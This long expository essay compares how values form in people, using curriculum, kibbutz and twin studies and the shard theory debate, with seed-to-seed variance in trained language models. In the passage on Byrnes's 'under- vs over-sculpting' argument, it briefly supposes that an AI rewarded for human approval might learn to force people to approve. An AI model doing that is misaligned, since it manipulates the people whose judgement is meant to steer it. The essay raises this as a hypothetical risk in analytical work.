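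Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied under the old curriculum and some under the new one. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because they differed in age and came from different provinces. The researchers therefore used a method called difference in differences, which in outline fits the equation

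attitude = province effect + year-group effect + b × new curriculum.

The province effect covers lasting differences between provinces, such as those between a rich coastal province and a poor inland one. The year-group effect covers anything that influenced all students of the same age, such as the news. The remaining effect, b, is that of the curriculum. Suppose that average trust in officials rises from 5.0 to 5.6 between two year groups in a province that changes its curriculum, and from 5.2 to 5.4 in one that doesn't. Then b = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This estimate is right only if trust would have risen equally in both provinces without the curriculum change.

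The new curriculum often worked as intended. Students who had used it trusted government officials more, had a more favourable view of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views on democracy and political participation changed too. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed.

These students had done extremely well in entrance exams on the textbook material, so they may have absorbed it better than most. Some may also have repeated what they had been taught rather than what they believed, and the mixed evidence on behaviour makes that harder to dismiss. Still, a fairly modest change in what teenagers read at school apparently had effects that lasted into university.

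b measures how far the average moved, but a curriculum can move the average without making students more alike. Suppose students average 5 on an attitude scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the government wants everyone at 7. Three curricula could each raise the average to 6. The first adds a point to every student's score. The second moves each student halfway to 7. The third raises the scores of a random half of the students by two points and has no effect on the others.

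| | Average | Standard deviation | Typical distance from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new curriculum | 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Adds one point to everyone | 6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Moves everyone halfway to 7 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Adds two points to half the students | 6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The typical distance is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. All three curricula leave a bias of one point and would produce b = 1 in a study like the Chinese one, but the second halves the spread and the third widens it slightly. The average effect alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened in China.

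Unlike the first curriculum, the second corrects each student according to how far they are from the goal. A textbook can't do this because it is the same for everybody, like the predator smell in the experiment on clonal fish. A teacher who marks essays can do it to some extent. In AI training, feedback on a model's own outputs is more like the teacher's marking, since a model that strays farther from what the developer rewards can receive a larger correction.

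### Cooperation on the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim tried to shape values much more thoroughly than any textbook does. Their founders built them on common ownership and equal shares, and many once raised children together in communal houses. If upbringing can make people generally cooperative, we would expect to see that effect in kibbutzim.

Ruffle and Sosis (2006), in *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias*, tested this with a game for real money. Two people who don't know each other's identity have access to the same 100 shekels, and each decides privately how much to take. If they ask for more than 100 in total, both get nothing. Otherwise each keeps what they took, and the experimenters increase the remainder by half and divide it equally. If one player takes x and the other takes y, the first player ends up with

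x + 0.75(100 − x − y) = 75 + 0.25x − 0.75y.

For each extra shekel a player takes, that player therefore gains a quarter of a shekel and the other loses three quarters, as long as the total they take stays within 100. Both end up with 75 shekels if neither takes anything, but with only 50 if each takes 50.

Kibbutz members cooperated more with fellow members than with city residents. When they played with city residents, they cooperated no more than city residents did with one another. At least in this game, communal life had not produced a willingness to cooperate that extended to strangers. A researcher who had watched members only with one another could easily have concluded that it had.

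Even the cooperation among members may owe little to upbringing. Ruffle and Sosis concluded that self-selection explained most of it, because people can choose to join a kibbutz or leave it. Suppose that children raised on a kibbutz vary in cooperativeness as much as children elsewhere, and the least cooperative quarter leave as adults. If the children's scores follow a bell curve, the average among those who stay will be 0.42 standard deviations higher than among all the children, and the spread will be about 30% narrower. The kibbutz will seem to have made people more cooperative and more alike, even though it hasn't changed anyone's values.

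## Values that change after people leave home

Children raised on a kibbutz can leave it when they grow up, and most other people also leave the home they grew up in. Parents can take a twelve-year-old to church, but they have little say over whether she still goes at thirty. A survey of adults therefore reflects both what they learned at home and what they have learned since.

Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, combined repeated surveys of young twins with a single round of data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the shared environment, including what parents teach, grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. But genes had a sizeable influence on the attitudes of twins in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and that influence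 stayed about the same for the rest of adult life.

In these results, fraternal twins are about as alike as identical twins while both live at home, and the difference between the two kinds appears later. Leaving home may not cause that difference, though, because people choose when to leave, and those who leave early may already be different.

Genes may also start to influence some values earlier than others. The study of adopted children in Colorado found that genes already affected conservatism at age 12, but it found little or no genetic influence on the same children's religious attitudes.

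### Religion at home and at thirty-three

Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, looked for the same change in religion. They surveyed 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of male twins from Minnesota, with an average age of 33. The men answered nine questions on topics such as prayer, attendance at services and the importance of faith in daily life. They answered each one twice, once about the present and once about when they were growing up. The typical gaps in the table are calculated from the correlations and standard deviations.

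| | Growing up, as recalled | At about 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, from 0 to 30 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Identical twins' correlation | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fraternal twins' correlation | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Genes | 12% | 44% |
| Shared environment | 56% | 18% |
| Nonshared environment | 32% | 38% |
| Typical gap between identical twins, in points | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Typical gap between fraternal twins, in points | 5.2 | 7.8 |

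The share of variance due to the home fell by two thirds, but this exaggerates the decline because total variance grew from about 32 to 52. The home's absolute contribution halved, from about 18 to 9, while the contribution of genes rose from 4 to 23 and that of the nonshared environment from 10 to 20. Even identical twins ended up 40% further apart than they remembered being as boys.

These estimates are rough because there were so few pairs. The genetic share could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 40% in childhood and from 12% to 66% in adulthood. But a model in which the contributions of genes and the home stayed the same at both ages fitted the data significantly worse. Marriages between equally devout people probably inflate the estimates for the home, as in the political studies, but they should do so at both ages, so they can't easily explain the fall in the home's share.

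Memory is a bigger worry. Brothers probably remember how often the family went to church better than how much each of them believed, which would make them look more alike as children than they were. Koenig and colleagues point out that the men's ratings of their own childhood religiousness correlated at 0.68 with their twins' ratings of it, but twins can also agree on an inaccurate family story.

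Better support comes from earlier research that Koenig and colleagues cite, in which adults described how religious their childhood homes had been. Among people raised by their biological parents, these descriptions correlated at 0.53 with how religious they were as adults. Among adoptees, the correlation was 0.10. If people simply remembered their homes as being like their present selves, the correlation should have been high in both groups. The low figure for adoptees also suggests that a religious home has little lasting effect on faith unless parents pass on their genes too.

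Studies of teenagers, which don't depend on distant memories, mostly agree with the Minnesota results. Among Finnish 16-year-olds, the heritability of religious fundamentalism was 0.11 for girls and 0.22 for boys, while most studies of adults put the heritability of religiousness between about 0.3 and 0.5. Exceptions include a study of Australian men that found no heritability for church attendance.

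Koenig and colleagues also separated outward religion, such as attending services and observing holidays, from inward religion, such as prayer and the importance of faith. The share due to the home fell from 53% to 18% for outward religion and from 44% to 24% for inward religion, but only the change in outward religion was statistically significant. This makes sense if the boys were alike partly because they obeyed their parents. A boy whose parents take him to church every week scores high on attendance whatever he believes.

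Grace's inference has to allow for this later change. Adults keep learning for years after their parents stop teaching them, whereas a finished AI model's parameters stay fixed unless somebody trains it further. Some of the difference between adults therefore arose too late to be an error in their upbringing. In Minnesota, the gap between identical twins was only about 70% as large in childhood as in adulthood. But if obedience made the boys look more alike than they were, the real gap between their childhood values was larger than that.

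### German twins at different ages

Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues asked German twins aged about 17 and 23 how close they felt to the country's eight most successful parties, and ordered the parties from left to right. Genes had more influence in the older group. The shared environment had little influence and tended to matter less with age, though parents still had a direct effect that did not depend on genes. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* (Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern for taking part in politics and social life.

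Kandler and colleagues expected the same for authoritarianism and for the preference that some groups dominate others. They registered in advance their predictions that differences due to genes would grow with age, and that the correlation between the genes parents pass on and the home they provide would matter less. They then compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27.

Neither prediction held. The only clear change was in influences that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings. These influences on authoritarianism were negligible at 15 and stronger in each older group, which also increased the total spread in authoritarianism. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins talk about politics more as they grow up, with each other and with mutual friends. If so, their surroundings can keep making them alike after their parents' influence fades.

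The failed predictions don't show that genetic influence stays constant. The oldest group included only 171 identical and 110 fraternal pairs in which both twins answered. Twin correlations from so few pairs would give a heritability estimate with a standard error of about 0.2. Data from parents and siblings make the estimate more precise, but the study could still have missed a moderate rise.

Each scale also had only four items, with a reliability of 0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for group dominance. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, the nonshared environment accounted for 14% of the variance in authoritarianism and 37% in group dominance. Identical twins would then be 37% as far apart as strangers on authoritarianism and 61% on group dominance. The figure for authoritarianism is lower than any estimate for conservatism or the moral foundations, so people with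 the same genes and home can end up with quite similar values, at least on this subject.

### Why studies of age can disagree

A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages at one time, so its results can mix the effect of age with the effect of birth year. The youngest twins in the study by Kandler and colleagues were born in 2003–04 and the oldest in 1990–93. If the older twins grew up watching one family television while the younger ones each had a phone, the older twins might have been more alike at every age. A single survey would then make it seem that twins become more alike as they grow up.

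A longitudinal study avoids this problem by following the same people, but some participants drop out, and events such as a war or a recession can change everyone's answers between surveys. Hatemi and colleagues used longitudinal data for the young and cross-sectional data for adults. The jump in genetic influence appears at roughly the age where the data switch from one kind to the other, so differences between the samples may have contributed to it.

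Researchers can also use the two designs to answer different questions. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes a study that followed twins for ten years. Genes and environment both helped keep people's ideology stable, but changes came mainly from the environment. That seems to contradict the idea that genes become more important with age.

The heritability of people's views can rise after they leave home even if genes contribute no more to the variance than before. Suppose that genes contribute 0.4 to the variance in teenagers' views, the shared home 0.4 and everything else 0.2. Heritability is then 0.4. If the home's contribution drops to 0.1 after the teenagers leave, the total variance falls to 0.7 and heritability rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Every change in anyone's views has come from the environment.

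This can't fully explain the change in the Minnesota men, because genes also contributed more to their religiousness in absolute terms. Genes could gain influence this way if people keep learning from experiences that some find more rewarding than others do.

### How often adults change their minds

Shares of variance don't show how often individual adults change their values. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can show this, but values can be stable in more than one sense. If everyone's score rises by one point, the average changes but people's ranking doesn't, so the correlation between the two surveys is 1. If half the people rise by a point and half fall by a point, the average stays the same but the ranking may change. Careless answers also change the ranking, even if nobody's values have changed.

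In Minnesota, the men's average score fell by 1.8 points between childhood and adulthood. Their ranking also changed, since their childhood and adult scores correlated at 0.52. With two scores per person, researchers can't tell how much of the change in ranking was real rather than measurement error. With three surveys, they can check whether a new answer lasts.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this with the General Social Survey, which questioned American adults three times over four years. They analysed 183 survey questions and combined scales, covering subjects such as abortion, race, trust, politics and church attendance. Suppose a woman answers yes in the first survey and no in the second. If she has changed her mind for good, she will probably answer no in the third. If she has a settled opinion and one of the answers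 was a slip or a passing mood, her first answer predicts the third as well as her second does. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted the equation

third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistently people answer. If φ is 0.5, the earlier answers are equally informative, which suggests settled opinions. A φ closer to 1 suggests that changes last.

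Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 items showed no evidence of lasting change. When asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second surveys, and 147 of them repeated the new answer in the third. If all 257 had settled opinions, about half, or 129, should have repeated it by chance. Kiley and Vaisey treat the excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. By the same reasoning, they found lasting change in less than 1% of people on most items and no more than 5% on any item.

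Those percentages are probably about half what they should be. If x people really changed their minds and half of the remaining 257 − x repeated their new answer by chance, then

x + (257 − x)/2 = 147,

which gives x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. That is still a small number, and most of the changed answers were temporary or mistaken.

The method measures changes in people's relative positions. If all Americans became equally more tolerant, the change would appear in α, not φ, so a low φ doesn't mean that a country's average opinion has stayed the same. Careless answers also push φ towards 0.5, which can hide real changes.

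### The impressionable years

According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and their attitudes then stay much the same. Another theory is that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout life. Krosnick and Alwin tested both theories in 1989 and favoured the impressionable years hypothesis.

*Opening “Openness to Change”* supports the idea that young adults are more sensitive to new information than older adults, even when both are exposed to the same event. The paper used Watergate, the scandal that led President Nixon to resign in 1974 and that reached old and young alike, to test whether young adults change more simply because more happens to them.

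In the American panels, younger adults made more lasting changes than older adults on only some opinions. Of the 108 items with some evidence of lasting change, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between the two groups. Younger people made more lasting changes on 14 of these, and older people on eight. For trust in other people and for calling oneself liberal or conservative, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Older people made more lasting changes on, for example, whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to think about until later in life. The survey excludes anyone under 18, so it would miss values that settle earlier.

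Adults made lasting changes in their views on all six questions about gay rights, at a time when Democratic leaders, including President Obama, were declaring their support for gay marriage. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but few individuals changed their views for good. Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. So national opinion can change a great deal even if most adults keep the views they formed when young.

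Changes that other people can see also tended to last longer. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes it easier to keep going. A change of party was more likely to last than a shift between liberal and conservative views, which a person can make without telling anyone. Some of the stability of adult values may therefore come from people's social ties rather than from anything fixed in the person.

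Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that short panel studies have made researchers too quick to conclude that lasting change is rare after the early years. Longer panels increasingly show values changing after major life transitions. Lersch therefore proposes a model that allows for both strong early influence and later adaptation, and applies it to six long-running panels.

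Small rates of change can add up over decades, and a four-year panel is too short to show this. If every two years 1.6% of adults permanently changed their minds about abortion after rape, and everyone was equally likely to do so, about 28% would change their minds at least once in forty years.

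## Whether heritable values can also be learned

In several studies, genes account for more of the variance among adults than among children, even though adults have had decades longer to learn from experience. In October 2022 this pattern became part of a dispute among writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the values their developers intend. The dispute bears on the first condition of Grace's inference, that people get a large part of their values from examples and not mainly from their genes. The two sides disagreed about whether evidence of genetic influence is evidence against learning.

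### Shard theory

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope, a PhD student at Oregon State University, had set out their "shard theory" of human values that September. They argued that genes build fairly simple reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar, and that people learn everything else they care about.

*Shard Theory*, a later examination of the idea, gives their example of a baby who likes juice. The taste sets off a reward, and the baby learns that grabbing the pouch leads to that reward. Later the baby learns to move around looking for the pouch and to work out where it might be. The result is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular circumstances. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* applies the same process to friendship. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so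 the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person tends to seek the friend's company whenever the friend is near.

Turner and Pope's main argument is that genes can't directly attach feelings to learned concepts. Genes can connect taste receptors to a reward circuit because both form in predictable places. But each person learns the concept of death separately and probably stores it in different brain cells from everyone else, so genes can't specify a connection between those particular cells and fear. Whatever people feel about death in the abstract must therefore develop indirectly, with the help of learning.

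Pope also argued that people must learn most of what their brains contain, because the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to describe the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. One reader objected that a short computer program can generate a lot of orderly structure. The size of the genome limits how complicated the inborn instructions can be, but not how much of the brain they can shape.

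If the theory is right, people are the best available evidence on how a learner comes to care about anything. Turner asks the reader to imagine that aliens hand over several billion trained "protein computers", some of which share the reader's values. Any sensible researcher would drop other projects to find out how the aliens trained them. Turner thinks alignment researchers are already in that position but have spent too much time studying imaginary agents instead of people.

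### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that shard theory came close to a "blank slate" view, on which nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He pointed out that no serious version of that view holds that everything is learned. Even the strictest behaviourists of the 1920s accepted that a few things are rewarding from birth. He took shard theory to mean that everyone starts with the same few crude rewards and that the differences between people come from upbringing and culture.

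Twin studies contradict that. Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49 and usually very little effect of the shared home. His own list of heritable values included vegetarianism, sexual jealousy and foreign policy preferences. He also argued that heritability rises as people grow up for many traits, when it should fall if genes acted only before birth and experience then took over.

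Miller thought the argument about death rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. Some genetic variants happen to build animals that survive better, and those variants spread. This doesn't require genes to locate a finished concept in a brain, just as it doesn't require them to locate a finished spine. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which Miller would call a fear of death built into the body.

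He is right about evolution, but he and Turner were answering different questions. Turner agreed that evolution has made people good at avoiding death. His claim was about how each child comes to avoid it, and he denied only that genes build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death. Another participant illustrated the difference by saying that babies blink from birth but are not born afraid of dying in the abstract, or wanting dollar bills.

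### How genes act, and how much

Pope was surprised that anyone had read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in any given trait, including values, which is almost exactly the average Miller had cited. He said that the theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

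Pope also denied that everyone has the same reward circuits. Breeders have domesticated foxes by selection, and he thought this was possible only because foxes differ genetically in what they find rewarding. The foxes show that tameness is heritable, but the explanation based on reward circuits is his interpretation. As for age, he compared people to AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. A new agent acts at random, so its reward function has no visible effect on its behaviour. The longer it trains, the more its behaviour depends on that function. If genes act through reward, their influence should grow with experience in the same way.

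Miller's evidence refutes a theory in which people are born with identical rewards and differ only in upbringing, but it can't show how genes produce the differences. Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?*, warns that "heritable" wrongly suggests that our genes somehow program our behaviour. Byrnes repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises red-haired children, so parents neglect them and schools turn them away. Genes for red hair would then be correlated with low IQ scores, even though they don't affect the brain.

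High heritability is not evidence that genes build a trait directly. Genes control the number of fingers about as directly as they control anything, yet that number has low heritability. Miller's long list of heritable values is therefore not evidence against learning. It doesn't support shard theory either, because Pope's version would have fit an average heritability of 0.3 or 0.7 equally well.

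Part of the disagreement was over the word "values". Byrnes, whose work on the brain had inspired much of shard theory, complained that Turner and Pope use it where he would say "desires". He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and he obviously doesn't have a gene for each. Twin studies measure broad priorities such as tradition or obedience. People could learn each of their particular desires while their genes influenced what most of those desires had in common.

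At the end of the exchange, Turner wrote that he and Miller seemed to agree on most points. Miller had said from the start that he had very little confidence either way about whether the theory could be revised to fit the genetic evidence.

### How learned values become heritable

Byrnes thinks that learning from reward should make values heritable, because people's genes give them different reward functions. As people keep learning throughout life, they settle into the ways of thinking and living that best suit their own reward functions.

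His example is a woman called Alice, whose inborn reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, though he admits that nobody knows what sort of reward function would do that. Alice has a sheltered childhood and never hears a case for authoritarianism, so she is not an authoritarian child. By adulthood she has met many people and read many things, so she has probably come across such arguments, and they appeal to her more than they do to most people. An identical twin with the same reward function would tend to end up with similar views, even if raised in another family, and a fraternal twin would be less likely to. A twin study would therefore find Alice's opinions heritable even though she wasn't born with them.

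The account also depends on people unlearning what they learned as children. Byrnes thinks they usually do, because moving house, changing jobs and falling in love each give them a chance to try a way of living that their parents never showed them or had made unattractive. He accepts that some things learned in childhood last for good, such as regional accents and some phobias.

A small calculation shows what this does to the shares of variance. Suppose g is the position on some question that suits a person's reward function, and p is the position they hold when they leave home. Each year they cover a fraction k of the remaining distance between the two. After t years their position is

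v = g + (p − g)(1 − k)ᵗ.

In the table, k is 0.1. Genes alone determine g, and the home alone determines p. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Everything else adds a constant 0.5.

| Years since leaving home | Genes | Shared home | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 16% | 34% | 49% |
| 10 | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 39% |

These parents have a large effect on their children's views at first, but almost none twenty years later. Heritability rises from zero to 60%, even though genes in this model affect views only by making some more rewarding than others.

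### Why praise is a weak reward

Parents could still shape their children's values if they controlled what their children find rewarding, but Byrnes argues that they hardly do. If a boy enjoys defiance, he feels pleasure the moment he has a defiant thought. The pleasure attaches to exactly that thought and is always rewarding, by definition. Byrnes imagines this happening 3,000 times a day.

Parents might praise a child a few times a day. They can't see the child's thoughts, so they have to praise behaviour, and sometimes they praise a child who has misbehaved without getting caught. The child also may not enjoy the praise, and a fourteen-year-old may want to change his new haircut because a parent approves of it.

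On this view, children learn from their parents' rewards how to get on in their parents' company. That would explain why brothers were so alike in church attendance while they lived at home and less alike later. Byrnes also cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who pointed out in the 1970s that the evolutionary interests of parents and children only partly overlap. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have made children easy for their parents to indoctrinate. Children do absorb other people's values, but Byrnes thinks they copy people they like and admire, who are often slightly older children. The American surveys of party loyalty fit this fairly well, since children who felt supported by their parents were more likely to adopt what they took to be their parents' party.

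AI developers, by contrast, can choose the reward function themselves.

### Where the account fits the evidence, and where it strains

Party affiliation looks like an exception, because the home matters much more for it than genes do. In what Byrnes calls "setting defaults", Americans take a party or a religion from the people around them as children, and they have little reason to leave because each is broad enough to suit many temperaments. He also thinks parents can "seed ideas", since few people try an obscure craft or an unusual faith unless somebody introduces them to it. For example, only about one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is far more likely than that to live there as an adult. By contrast, everyone has tried out dishonesty and vanity by adulthood, whatever their parents taught.

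This makes the account testable, because it predicts that parents should have the most lasting influence on values their children would otherwise never have come across. Existing studies don't sort values by whether children would have come across them anyway. But the shared environment explained much of the variation in American twins' attitudes to abortion, which is awkward for Byrnes because an American adult can hardly avoid hearing both sides.

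Byrnes goes further in comments on his *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), writing that nobody in a child's surroundings can permanently shape the child's values to any measurable extent. That is too strong, because in the Minnesota adoption study the environment that parents provided still affected most of the seven attitudes when the children were over 30. His general account is consistent with this if the drift is slow or stops partway, but then he can't also say that parental influence disappears.

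The timing is a harder problem for Byrnes. In the table, heritability keeps rising through people's thirties. In the data on political attitudes, it appears by the early twenties and then stays level, so any drift must be nearly over within a few years of leaving home. Panel surveys also suggest this, since few adults permanently change their answers. Byrnes can reply that most adults have already arrived at what suits them, but we would expect the same stability if people simply stopped learning.

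A change in circumstances can help distinguish the two explanations, because people should respond to it at any age if they are still learning, but not if they have stopped. Byrnes points to the rapid shift in American opinion on gay marriage. Adults made lasting changes in their views on gay rights in those years, which favours continued learning, at least on that subject.

The ten-year twin study of political ideology traced changes mainly to the environment, and The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter says the same of psychological traits in general. That fits the later part of Byrnes's story, when people have settled near g and events push them away from it for a while, but not the earlier part, when Alice changes because of her genes. In the model above, leaving aside the "everything else", genes account for half of the variance in how far people move from the positions they held on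 leaving home. Between about 18 and 30, identical twins should therefore change in more similar ways than fraternal twins do. Researchers could check this with surveys that follow the same twins through those years.

### Telling inborn rewards from inborn values

Suppose genes account for 40% of the variance in respect for authority and the home accounts for none. Identical twins will correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins at 0.2. These correlations are the same whether genes make obedience pleasant, so that people learn to respect authority, or build the respect directly into the brain.

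Among American twins, the heritability of views on property tax was 0.41. Evolution can't have given anyone an opinion about property tax, so at least some heritable values must also be learned. Miller could accept this, because genes might build in a general concern for fairness or for one's own possessions, which people then apply to taxes. The dispute then remains open only for concerns old enough for evolution to have shaped, such as loyalty to kin or disgust.

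To test whether genes set a value directly or only affect what people find rewarding, researchers could study people who have had little exposure to an idea. If genes only affect what people find rewarding, they can't make a difference to authoritarianism until people meet authoritarian arguments, so its genetic variance should be small in sheltered communities and grow when outside ideas arrive. If genes set the value itself, it should appear at about the same age everywhere. Researchers would have to compare absolute variances rather than heritability, because new ideas would also add non-genetic differences, which could keep heritability from rising even as the genetic variance grew.

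Researchers could also test this by studying people after a drug or an illness changes what they find rewarding. If Byrnes is right, these people's values should change gradually, as they encounter familiar things again and find them more or less pleasant. A value that genes built in directly should stay the same. But low mood alone may change a depressed patient's answers on a questionnaire, so the researchers would need to wait and ask again.

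Some genetic influences are neither inborn values nor inborn rewards. One reader of Byrnes suggested that a small, weak child has more to fear from aggressive people, and so may learn to be more anxious than a strong child with the same reward function. A comment on *Heritability: Five Battles* describes research suggesting that people are born inclined to notice snakes rather than afraid of them, as psychologists once thought they might be. Someone who keeps noticing snakes has more chances to learn that they are dangerous. A study could therefore rule out inborn values without showing that the genetic influence comes from inborn rewards.

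### From inborn rewards to trained ones

Pope and Turner, who developed shard theory, both went on to questions about AI. Filan (2023) interviewed Pope that June and asked whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue one goal or have a jumble of desires that different situations bring out. Turner later wrote that he had burned out on the theory and turned to experiments, and that he had found evidence of several such situational influences in a single network trained to solve mazes. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls the theory incomplete rather than wrong, and raises the question of what happens if the shards that can plan ahead take control of the rest. If Turner is right about the jumble, two systems could give the same answers on a values questionnaire and still act differently in situations the questionnaire didn't cover.

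Byrnes's account matters more for the size of the spread. If he is right, much of the difference between people comes from differences in their reward functions. Two brothers who disagree about authority may each have accurately learned what suits them. That part of the human spread is not the learning error Grace wants to estimate, and it should be absent among AI systems trained with the same reward function. On this view, identical twins are a better comparison for these AI systems than siblings or compatriots.

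Even a shared reward function doesn't guarantee shared values. Byrnes grants that if Nelson Mandela's identical twin had spent his life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, he would probably have had quite different goals. Values also depend on when learning stops. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a hypothetical AI that learns from reward much as a brain does. The longer its desires keep changing, the more closely they match the reward function, including any mistakes in it. If the reward depends on human approval, for example, the AI may learn to force people to approve. If its desires stop changing early, they depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random seed.

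In AI training terms, stopping early risks more variance, while training longer reduces the variance but leaves any bias in the reward function. Byrnes doesn't think this describes current language models well. He attributes their mostly good behavior to imitation of human writing, and expects reward to matter more as developers rely on it more.

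## Language models trained again from the same recipe

Researchers can test directly whether chance early in training affects an AI system's values, and by how much, by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed. This gives them more control than the biologists had over their clonal fish, whose mothers differed in some unintended way.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

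The best-known early study of this kind is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on fresh examples of the kind they were trained on. Nothing in the training favours one of these models over another, so which one comes out depends on the seed. The models may behave very differently on other kinds of examples.

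Misleading training data should cause bias, because every run should learn the same wrong lesson. Data that are consistent with more than one lesson may instead cause variance, because each run may learn a different one.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times, with a different random seed each time. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, each model's judgements had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's, so the 100 models seemed interchangeable.

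The researchers then had the models compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two similarity scores shows which sex a model associates with a profession. The correlation between this difference and the real percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. A model's score on the ordinary test was only weakly correlated with how much it relied on the stereotype (0.21). Models from the same pretraining seed also tended to be alike, so fine-tuning had not erased the effects of chance in pretraining.

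On a separate test of stereotypes, the five pretrained models' scores differed by 3.35 points. The top six models on the test's public leaderboard differed by less, even though they varied in size, architecture and data.

### Fifty pretraining runs

BERT can't hold a conversation, but newer research uses models that generate text. *PolyPythias*, with ten runs at each of five sizes, found that training went much the same way whatever the seed. Only two runs stood out in accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models, and both had a sudden jump in prediction error during training.

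Similar accuracy hid a good deal of disagreement about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ between models trained from different seeds ended at about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models with that κ choose different answers to about three questions in eight. These models are weak, so many of their answers are probably guesses, which a new seed can easily change.

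Scores for gender bias varied a lot between seeds as well. *PolyPythias* attributes this to small and poorly written tests rather than real differences between the models. Flawed tests could also explain the 3.35-point range among the BERT models. They are a less likely explanation for the results on professions, because noise in a test would not make models from the same pretraining seed resemble each other.

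### Measuring the distance between two runs

Comparing chosen answers misses some differences. Two models may both favour "wrong" as the next word after "Lying to a friend is", although one gives it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer and colleagues therefore compare all the probabilities that two models give to the possible next tokens. If the models' probabilities for a token s are p(s) and q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

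KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum covers every possible token. It is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose that only "wrong" and "fine" are possible, and that one model gives them 80% and 20% while the other gives them 50% each. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or 0.28 bits. The researchers averaged this measure over pairs of seeds and over thousands of positions in ordinary text.

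The distance between runs went through four phases over about 143,000 training steps. It did not shrink steadily, as one might expect for models that learn to predict the same text.

| Training steps | What the models' predictions reflect | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing, since all tokens get similar probabilities | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
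| 256 to 2,000 | The preceding text, which they begin to use | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | The preceding text, which they use increasingly well | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The smallest models' predictions improved throughout training, but the models were about as different from one another at the end as at the start. Models can therefore get better at a task without becoming more alike.

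The runs agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Most words that express moral judgement, such as "cruel" and "disloyal", are among those on which the runs agreed less. But the measure also counts it as a difference if one model uses "cruel" where another uses "brutal", so a large divergence doesn't necessarily mean that two models would judge an act differently.

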